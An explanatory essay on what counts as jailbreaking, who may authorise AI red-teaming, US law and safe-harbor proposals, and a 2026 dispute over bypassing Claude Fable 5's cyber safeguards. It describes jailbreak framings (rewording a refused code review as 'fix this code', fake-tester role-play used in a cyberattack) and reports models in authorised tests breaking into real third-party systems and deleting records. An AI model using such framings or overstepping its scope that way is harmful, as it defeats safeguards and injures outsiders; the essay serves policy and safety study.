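Defining jailbreaking as getting past a barrier matches actual usage best. It explains why AISI and OpenAI speak of jailbreaks even when the testing is authorized, and why METR didn't need the word for a model without guardrails. The definition fits innocent users poorly, and it doesn't explain why people disagree about what to call fine-tuning.

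People use "elicitation" when someone is trying to find out how well a model can perform, whether or not a safeguard is in the way. The contracted evaluator in the thought experiment therefore both elicited a capability and jailbroke the model. The criminal also jailbroke it, but had no interest in measuring its best performance and could stop at the first useful answer.

The best criterion for the moral difference is what happens to the output, if the output includes the method as well as the answer. This criterion puts the academic who withholds the method closer to the evaluator than to the criminal, which seems right even though the academic broke the rules. It distinguishes the two people who fine-tune an open-weight model, which permission can't do. It also explains why a well-meaning evaluator who publishes a working method too early may do something wrong, which purpose alone wouldn't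 explain. A criminal who is arrested before the attack is no exception, because the answer had already reached someone who meant to use it for harm.

The criterion relies partly on purpose, since whether an answer is in safe hands depends on what its holder wants. Permission also matters morally, partly because it can come with conditions on the output. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication. An academic who acts without permission may be just as careful, but the developer has no agreement to rely on.

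## Who gives permission, and what it covers

Permission to test a closed AI model has to come from its developer, who decides which version the tester sees, for how long, and often what the tester may publish. In 2026, this permission takes four main forms.

| Form | Who can get it | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation agreement | Government institutes and private evaluators that the developer chooses | Tests of a particular model, sometimes before release or with safeguards off | Other uses of the same access |
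| Bug bounty | People the programme accepts | Attacks on the safeguards that the programme names | Flaws outside the programme's scope |
| Vetted access | Organizations that pass the developer's checks | Work in a sensitive field with looser safeguards | Attacks on the safeguards that remain |
| Exception in a usage policy | Users who meet its conditions | Some security work that might otherwise break the rules | The consent of whoever owns the system under test |

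Everyone else has to follow the ordinary terms of service. OpenAI's terms say users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" on its services, and Anthropic's prohibit "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures". Neither clause mentions motive, so an academic who jailbreaks a model breaches the terms just as a criminal does. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* warn that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also covers people who reach Claude through cloud providers, resellers and other companies' products.

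The exceptions are narrower than the prohibitions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI extended its legal protection for researchers to academic work on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper, but describes the wording as ambiguous. According to Neowin, Anthropic's revised 2025 cybersecurity policy prohibits malicious attacks on computers and networks but still supports looking for vulnerabilities with proper consent.

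Security work of this kind needs two permissions. Anthropic can allow a customer to use Claude for it, but only a computer system's owner can agree to an attack on that system. Both permissions are also needed with Claude Mythos, the version with looser safeguards for vetted organizations. Through vetting, Anthropic learns who the customer is, but not whether the owner of every system the customer probes has agreed.

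### How much access evaluators get

An evaluation agreement can give evaluators far more access to a model than the public has, but they often get less than they need. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the output. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and the ability to fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model's internal states and safety classifiers. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. Access to a helpful-only model is also black-box if the evaluator can't look inside the model.

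Evaluators also get little time. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that in one to three weeks, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests, build scaffolding for the model or repeat failed runs. In METR's guidelines, this work is a normal part of elicitation, so a short agreement is likely to leave a larger elicitation gap. Developers have reasons to keep the period short. A long evaluation takes up their employees' time and may delay a release, and the model may change so much during it that the evaluators test something different from the final product.

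Evaluators also have to take some information on trust. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, but this assurance was no substitute for seeing the results. Charnock and colleagues class such yes-or-no statements as minimal disclosure. Fuller disclosure would include the methods and sample sizes of the company's internal tests, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts.

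Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice undertake to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code states that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, about four times what AISI and Apollo had. It is less exact about access. It says that "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but doesn't explain what an evaluator should receive in each case. Charnock and colleagues propose matching these three standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, with more information at each level, though a company that signs the code could interpret the standards differently.

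### The owner and the people at risk

Permission has a clearer basis in penetration testing. Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to try to break into its patient records. The hospital owns the system, would suffer if the test crashed it, and wants to know its weaknesses. It can tell the firm which machines to attack and when to stop. The patients have not agreed to the test, but the hospital is already responsible for protecting their records and has good reason to keep the test from harming them.

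An AI developer owns its model in much the same way, and a careless tester could disrupt its service. But the most serious harm from a jailbreak would fall on other people. If a jailbroken model helps someone write malware, the victims are whoever runs the vulnerable software. If it helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims could be anyone. These people have no contract with the developer or the tester, and nobody could get their consent in advance. The developer could lose its reputation and customers, and perhaps be sued, which gives it some reason to care about the victims but doesn't entitle it to accept the danger for them.

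A developer's permission may therefore not be enough to justify a dangerous test. Its refusal may not be enough to make a careful test wrong either, since the people at risk might want it done. If the hospital refuses a test, it is mostly deciding about its own system, whereas a developer that refuses one may be keeping the public from learning about a danger they face.

In the United States, a copyright exemption lets researchers bypass some software locks for good-faith security research, and they can buy a device and examine it themselves. A researcher who downloads an open-weight model is in a similar position. Longpre and colleagues found that independent researchers concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama 2, the latter partly because they could attack it on their own computers without having their accounts closed. ChatGPT, Claude and other closed models run on the developer's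 servers, so the developer can block a tester at any time.

### Companies that choose their own examiners

The developer decides who may test a model and also stands to lose from a bad result, which Longpre and colleagues see as a conflict of interest. They report that connections inside a company seem to help researchers get into its access programmes, and that some applicants never receive an answer. When they wrote, Meta and Anthropic had legal protections for security researchers, but each company reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The paper reviewed seven leading developers, and according to a Stanford HAI policy brief on it, none offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

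Longpre and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers, but they do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author. Southen found that Midjourney's image generator had what he and Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Boucher, a trust and safety researcher, has also written that a service banned him for testing an AI system for harmful content.

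These reports come from the researchers themselves, and they don't show how common suspensions are. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence leaves out people who were too worried to start the research. Fear of losing an account can also affect which questions researchers ask. Some may choose harmless-looking attacks on text over tests of tools or disturbing images, so the most dangerous behavior may get the least outside attention.

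Developers and evaluators can reply that permission does more than protect a company from criticism. It makes the tester accountable, because the developer knows who is running the test and can end the arrangement. It also lets the two sides agree on how to handle dangerous results. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, records of what each evaluator did, and access only to what the work requires. Finally, permission gives the tester someone to report to. OpenAI could quickly fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent partly because the two were already working together.

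These are good reasons to put conditions on testing, but they don't show that the developer has to choose the testers or judge their conduct. A university could check a researcher's identity and require the same care with results. But as long as a model is closed, only the developer can supply a helpful-only version, switch off its classifiers or repair the weakness, so outsiders can reduce their dependence on the developer but can't eliminate it. Even AISI, which has its own public mandate, depended on OpenAI for this kind of access.

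### What American law says about jailbreaking

Breaching a company's terms can also lead to legal trouble. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, allows criminal charges and civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. Longpre and colleagues warn that AI developers could use it to sue researchers who make a model behave in ways the company did not intend, though they note that applying the law to such attacks is complicated. They also note that OpenAI alleged that the *New York Times*'s research into its model amounted to hacking when it tried to get the newspaper's lawsuit dismissed.

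In 2022, the Department of Justice adopted a policy against charging people for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. Protection therefore depends on how researchers behave and use their results, not only on whether they had permission. But the policy covers only criminal charges, so a company can still sue. It also applies to security flaws, which may not include a model's tendency to discriminate or produce abusive images.

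Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, researchers and security groups asked for an exemption for good-faith research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) recommended against it because what the researchers did probably wasn't circumvention, which would mean the prohibition didn't apply to them.

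The office considered three barriers that researchers had described:

- Accounts: someone who logs in with valid credentials has not circumvented the login system, even if she opened the account after a ban or plans to break the terms.
- Rate limits, which cap how often a user can send requests: a researcher who slows down to stay within the limit is complying with it.
- Safeguards: refusal training and filters don't control access to a copyrighted work in the sense the law requires, since an almost endless variety of prompts can get past them.

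The office added that even if safeguards did count as access controls, a jailbreak prompt would not seem to circumvent them. The system processes the prompt like any other text, and no one disables or damages the safeguard. The office distinguished this from jailbreaking a phone, where the owner gains access to the operating system.

According to the office, the contract and the company's control of the service are what restrict the research. One of its examples was a jailbreak study that left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of the main tests, partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions. An exemption would not have helped, because Baidu could still have suspended the accounts. Southen's case supported the same conclusion, since he opened two more Midjourney accounts after his bans and finished the project.

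The Librarian adopted the recommendation in full. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the outcome a partial win, because the Hacking Policy Council, one of the groups behind the request, had wanted the office to confirm that these research methods don't violate section 1201. The NTIA, a federal agency that the office must consult, had supported enabling the research. The win is limited because the office based its findings on a thin record and said it was not approving the conduct, and a court could read the law differently. The ruling also doesn't change contract law or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

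The U.S. Copyright Office encouraged researchers to return if they could show that section 1201 was causing harm. The next round has begun, with first comments due on 7 December 2026, according to the office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. A successful petition could protect researchers only from claims under section 1201 and could not make a company keep their accounts open.

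### Proposals for a safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two commitments to researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to penalize their accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake. Both would cover research into any behavior that the usage policy prohibits, including jailbreaks.

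In return, researchers would stay within the agreed scope, promptly report what they found, avoid harming users and respect other people's data. They would keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publishing them would be illegal. The company would not have the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith. If a later review found that she had broken the rules, she would lose the protection, so in principle a criminal would gain nothing by claiming to be a researcher.

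Judging good faith afterward works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions. A court can take months to decide, but a developer that sees a possible attack in progress may have to act within minutes. If the answer could help someone build a weapon, a finding of bad faith months later comes too late. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from criminals is the main difficulty, and they propose two ways to handle it. A trusted organization, such as a university, could approve researchers in advance and give them access through its own account, taking responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the developer could offer an appeals process with clear criteria, preferably under independent review. Advance approval is safer for dangerous subjects, but a company could still undermine it by accepting only a few friendly partners.

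A company can promise not to sue, but it can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution. Some images, for example, are illegal to generate in some places, even for research. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out to policymakers that Congress encourages protection for security research but had not done the same for AI safety research.

Part of the proposal now exists as a standard that companies can adopt. HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes for other organizations, introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It extends a 2022 standard for conventional security research. According to HackerOne's documentation, the new standard covers activities including the testing of unintended outputs and "safety bypasses". Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized. They also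 promise not to take legal action and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorized work, according to CyberScoop.

That last promise matters because others besides the developer might object to a test. But each company chooses whether to adopt the standard, so it helps least with the companies most hostile to outside research.

### Why a model can't check a claim of permission

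Written permission does not help a model recognize who has it. Someone who asks a model to help break into a network may claim that the owner has agreed, but the model receives this claim as text, just like the request. It can ask for a contract, but the user can paste in a forged one. A model with internet access could confirm that a security firm exists, but not that the user works there or that the firm's client has agreed to this particular attack.

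A simple calculation shows how little the claim is worth:

odds that the user is a genuine tester, after the claim = odds before the claim × (share of testers who make the claim ÷ share of criminals who make it)

When anyone can claim to have permission, the claim can be a slight reason for suspicion if criminals make it more often than genuine testers do. Suppose that 990 genuine testers and 10 criminals ask for help with an attack, so the odds that a given user is genuine are 99 to 1. If everyone claims to have permission, the odds don't change. If half of the testers and nine in ten criminals claim it, the claim comes from 495 testers and 9 criminals, and the odds that a user who makes it is genuine fall to 55 to 1.

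A credential is more useful if criminals find it hard to get. If all the testers have one but only one criminal in ten does, the odds that a user with the credential is a tester rise to 990 to 1. This is the case for checking identity outside the conversation, as vetted-access programmes do. Someone could still steal a vetted organization's login, and even one criminal among 991 users might be unacceptable if the possible harm were large enough.

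Attackers have already exploited this weakness. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. The Blaze's *'Unprecedented'* describes an espionage campaign by attackers with suspected links to China, who first tricked Claude with extended role-playing. Anthropic said they posed as legitimate security testers. They had neither Anthropic's permission to use Claude this way nor the consent of the organizations they attacked, but this false story helped them get Claude's cooperation.

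Refusing everyone who claims to have permission would have stopped this story from working, but it would also have turned away professional network testers. A developer can instead limit the harm from false claims, for example by monitoring the model's activity across many requests. Anthropic discovered the campaign in September 2025 through suspicious activity, not because Claude had recognized the role-play as false.

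### Authorized tests that reached real victims

Genuine permission can also fail to protect outsiders. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that Anthropic had authorized. One outside partner had built all the tests, and in each, Claude had to retrieve a secret piece of information from a machine in a fictional scenario. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access.

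None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. A human penetration tester would normally expect a list of permitted targets and stay within it. Claude had a goal and a false statement about its surroundings, and it worked for about 10 to 34 hours in each run.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and entered a security vendor's database | Insisted that it was in a simulation despite strong signs that it was not |
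| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target |
| Internal research model | Broke into accounts belonging to unrelated third parties | Concluded at first that the internet was a replica, then stopped when it realized its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems | Acted after it was unable to abort its task; Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

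Opus 4.7's mistake was most clearly about permission. It treated the company as a permitted target because the names matched and it could reach the company's systems from the exercise, without checking whether anyone had authorized the attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. A clear statement of scope might have helped, although Anthropic did not test whether it would have prevented the original attack.

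It would probably have helped less with Mythos 5. In similar reruns, clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate in a real incident could be quite different.

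Permission to test also meant that outsiders lost a protection, because the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, as is standard in such evaluations. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The evaluators had good reason to switch the safeguards off, but doing so made it much more important to isolate the tests from the internet.

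The incidents involved more than one testing partner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, again without cybersecurity safeguards, and the model took unauthorized actions online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. An experienced government institute and two leading developers had thus all run authorized tests in which models exceeded the permission given.

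Anthropic could allow its partner to run Claude without safeguards, but it could not consent to an attack on another company. The affected organizations learned of the tests only when Anthropic notified them afterwards. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards, and improved its monitoring and the isolation of its tests.

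Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, compared with the few days that AISI and Apollo had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs, but both must agree to any extension.

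## The 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement about what counts as a jailbreak led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic then shut them off for every customer. Researchers at Amazon had got Claude Fable 5 to find flaws in software after it refused a similar request. Administration officials considered this a dangerous bypass, but a security expert who read the researchers' paper described it as ordinary repair work. Anthropic's statements contain both descriptions.

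### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, to its partners in Project Glasswing, a group of organizations that use Anthropic's strongest models to defend important software.

According to Anthropic's system card for the two models, the cybersecurity safeguards start with a probe that reads the model's internal activations. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI classifier. If the probe and classifier together flag the conversation as potentially harmful, they block Fable 5, and on most services the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

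Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, is much better at hacking than Opus 4.8. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. In another exploit-writing test, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives its users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. This conclusion depends on the safeguards, because without them Fable 5 would have all of Mythos 5's ability, so a report of a way past them was bound to worry people who considered Mythos dangerous.

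### From a phone call to an export ban

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with people on several sides. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner, promptly told Anthropic about its researchers' finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

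On Friday, the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the warning came without notice and that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. But IAPP reports that a senior White House official gave Politico a different account, saying that officials had begged the company for hours to work with them and that export controls were a last resort.

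That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules count giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

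CNAS describes the order as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model. In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office says the order was based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and calls it a significant new application of that law. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not written these powers for models that people use over the internet.

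Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. But Amazon's finding concerned Fable 5's safeguards, since Mythos 5 had few cybersecurity safeguards to bypass. The official may have misspoken, or may have meant that bypassing Fable's safeguards gives a user Mythos.

The same official said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. That reason would apply to any way of getting Mythos-level help, regardless of what Amazon had found. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for controls before Fable 5 came out, and that Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by adding about 50 organizations to an approved list of Mythos users. Amazon's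 finding may therefore have prompted the order without being its only cause.

### "Fix this code"

The best public account of what the researchers did comes from Katie Moussouris, who helped set up the Pentagon's first bug bounty and now runs a security company. Anthropic privately asked for her opinion of the researchers' paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the paper.

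The researchers collected open-source programs with publicly known flaws and wrote new programs with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5 to review the code for security issues, and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and it produced patches. Finally, they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the patches work.

Moussouris denies that this was a guardrail bypass. Programmers who defend software need to find a flaw, fix it and check that the fix works, and she considers this the most valuable thing a model can do for security. She argues that the second request succeeded because it was defensive, and that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making its model worse at fixing code.

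Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, gives the counterargument that the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to learn where a program is weak. Moussouris does not dispute this but argues that defenders benefit more, which is a judgement about who is likely to make the request, not about the text of the exchange.

The two requests also show why the word "bypass" is hard to avoid. Fable 5 withheld information and then gave it when the request was reworded, just as ChatGPT did with the lock. If the refusal was correct, the later answer was a failure of the safeguards, but Moussouris's position makes most sense if the refusal was the mistake.

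Many security professionals agreed with her about the export controls. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organized an open letter, which SC Media reports was addressed to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. About 100 people had signed it by 15 June. The signers accepted that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and building exploits, but argued that the models are "not uniquely good" at it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could do similar code reviews, so the order would take a tool from defenders without stopping attackers.

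The signatures are good evidence that professional software defenders found such models useful, but weaker evidence about the seriousness of Amazon's finding, because Moussouris acknowledges that the colleagues who signed with her had not read the paper. Her independence was also disputed. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, and Kahn cites an Axios report that an official dismissed her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics do not affect whether her description of the experiment is accurate, and Anthropic's later account largely matches it.

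### What the comparison with weaker models shows

Anthropic's main defence was that the technique gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon to test other models on the flaws in the report, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tested on this could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

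These results are strong evidence that the demonstration provided no uplift, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do if other people used it. The researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, so that they could check the answers. But if most models can find a flaw, finding it doesn't show whether a prompt has unlocked the extra ability that separates Mythos 5 from other models.

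A better test would use difficult flaws that nobody has published. Suppose Mythos 5 finds 60 of 100 such flaws and Opus 4.8 finds 20. If Fable 5 also finds about 20 when asked only to fix the code, its safeguards are protecting the abilities that matter. If it finds 55, the officials' fear was justified, even though the original demonstration was harmless. Anthropic says the reported technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

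Officials told Anthropic that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, and IAPP reports that they felt they had "proof". They have published much less to support this claim than Anthropic has to dispute it. Their strongest public argument draws on Anthropic's own warning that it could not safely give everyone Mythos-level hacking skills. Amazon had then found that an ordinary sentence could change Fable 5's answer, which gave officials grounds for concern even before any criminal had tried the sentence on harder code.

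The government's reported remedy was less reasonable. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases throughout the industry. It also lists the US government among those who helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

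### A bypass, a minor jailbreak and routine work

Anthropic described the technique differently depending on the point it was making. On 12 June, it called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and added that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. On 30 June, it wrote that Amazon's researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, classed the jailbreaks reported so far as "minor", and said that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work.

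These statements are consistent if the refused request fell within Fable 5's safety margin, which Anthropic had made larger than for any earlier model. With a smaller margin, Fable 5 might have answered the first request, leaving no jailbreak to report. The larger margin made serious misuse harder but harmless jailbreaks more common.

In July, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. The classifiers are not supposed to block fixes for simple or already identified flaws, which count as benign. Finding flaws that other models can also find is "low-risk dual use", which Anthropic often allows but also often blocks as part of the margin. Under this list, asking Fable 5 to fix the code was mostly acceptable, and the refused request for a review was a borderline case.

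The exploit demonstration fits less easily because the same list puts exploit development under high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is supposed to refuse. Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing patches, but she and Anthropic may be describing the same code, since a test of a patch often has to trigger the flaw. If Anthropic judged the code by the kind of task, Fable 5 should block it. But when Anthropic called the work routine, it was judging the code by what it adds to existing tools, which is little because even Haiku 4.5 could write it.

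Anthropic's definition of a jailbreak is also hard to apply here, because it refers to unusual ways of prompting a model, and "fix this code" is one of the most ordinary requests a coding assistant gets.

### The new classifier

Anthropic considered the behavior low-risk but trained a new classifier to block it. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. An attacker who knows about the block would try something else, so the figure does not measure how often Fable 5 would resist a new wording.

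Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. She seems to have been wrong about the fix, at least for this technique, and partly right about the weakening, since the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in its announcement, so it is hard to judge whether the fix justified the extra false positives.

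The benefit is also hard to judge, because the blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws according to Anthropic's comparison. Opus 4.8 has safeguards and may refuse some requests, but for flaws as simple as those in the report, the main effect may be that a different model answers. The block would matter more for flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, a case the published comparison leaves open.

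On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group had more than 100 members, including federal agencies, and that Lutnick described two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had also promised to give the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. Because the new classifier and these promises came at the same time, the lifting of the controls doesn't show which of them satisfied officials, or whether officials ever came to think the original finding was minor.

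### How other findings fared

AISI jailbroke Fable 5 before Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic had given the institute the final version of the cybersecurity safeguards to test before release, and published the institute's interim findings in the system card on 9 June. Within a few hours of testing, AISI's red team developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual questions about offensive hacking, including how to find and exploit flaws. About two days later, the team had extended the jailbreak to tasks in which the model uses tools, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. The team could not yet reliably get it to complete long tasks.

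By these descriptions, AISI got further than Amazon. Its jailbreak produced help with offensive work, while Amazon's produced patches, tests and one simple demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless released Fable 5 while AISI was still testing, and said it would keep working with the institute to improve the safeguards. Anthropic's launch announcement described AISI's result as progress towards a universal jailbreak. The system card had been public for three days when the Commerce Department acted, but officials cited a company's report, not AISI's.

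Permission probably explains some of this. AISI tested the safeguards by agreement, and its findings came with warnings that the testing period was short and that the time taken did not measure their strength. Amazon's finding reached a cabinet secretary by telephone. Kahn notes that Amazon's reasons for testing the safeguards are unclear. It is therefore also unclear whether Amazon had any specific agreement to test them.

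However, the techniques differed in ways that could justify different reactions. Experts took hours to develop AISI's and days to extend it. Amazon's required a sentence that anyone might type by accident, so an attacker would need almost no skill to find it. An official who cared mainly about how many people could use a technique could reasonably worry more about Amazon's, if it led to something harmful.

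Anthropic had seen narrow jailbreaks of this general kind before the release. In a public bug bounty, people made about 100,000 attempts to get past very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. Two succeeded on a single task each, by reframing the task or adding software around the model, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Both tasks were among the simpler ones, with more legitimate uses. Anthropic reported the bounty as evidence that its safeguards were strong. It might have treated Amazon's finding similarly if not for the phone call.

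SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an independent hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts soon after its release, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic may have been right, but it had no agreed standard that the hacker or anyone else could use to check its answer.

Anthropic has since opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls the terms much more transparent than usual. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the programme excludes jailbreaks for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

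### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The government also had no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on. Anthropic outlined one on 30 June. In July it published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which drew on feedback from its Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

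The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth of capability gain: how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
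- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The capability gain score depends partly on the quality of the answers. It falls if only some answers work and an expert has to pick them out, because the attacker still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. A jailbreak with a high jailbreak tax, meaning that it makes the model perform much worse, should therefore score lower than one that leaves performance intact.

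The calculation can be written as:

provisional level = CJS-0 if capability gain is 0; otherwise, the level that matches the sum of the four scores

final level ≥ provisional level

Reviewers may raise the provisional level if the rubric seems to underestimate the danger, but they may not lower it. They could raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if it became more dangerous when combined with others. This rule prevents a developer from calculating an embarrassing score and then arguing it down, but the developer can still choose low scores on the axes at the start.

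The rating of Amazon's finding depends heavily on the first axis, capability gain. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the finding scores 0 on that axis and is rated CJS-0. The other axes then don't matter, even though the technique worked on several flaws, used three ordinary words and is now public. If a reviewer gave it even 1 point for capability gain, those features would count and the level could rise sharply. The administration and Anthropic could therefore reach very different levels even if they agreed on every other axis.

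### The same answer at two dates

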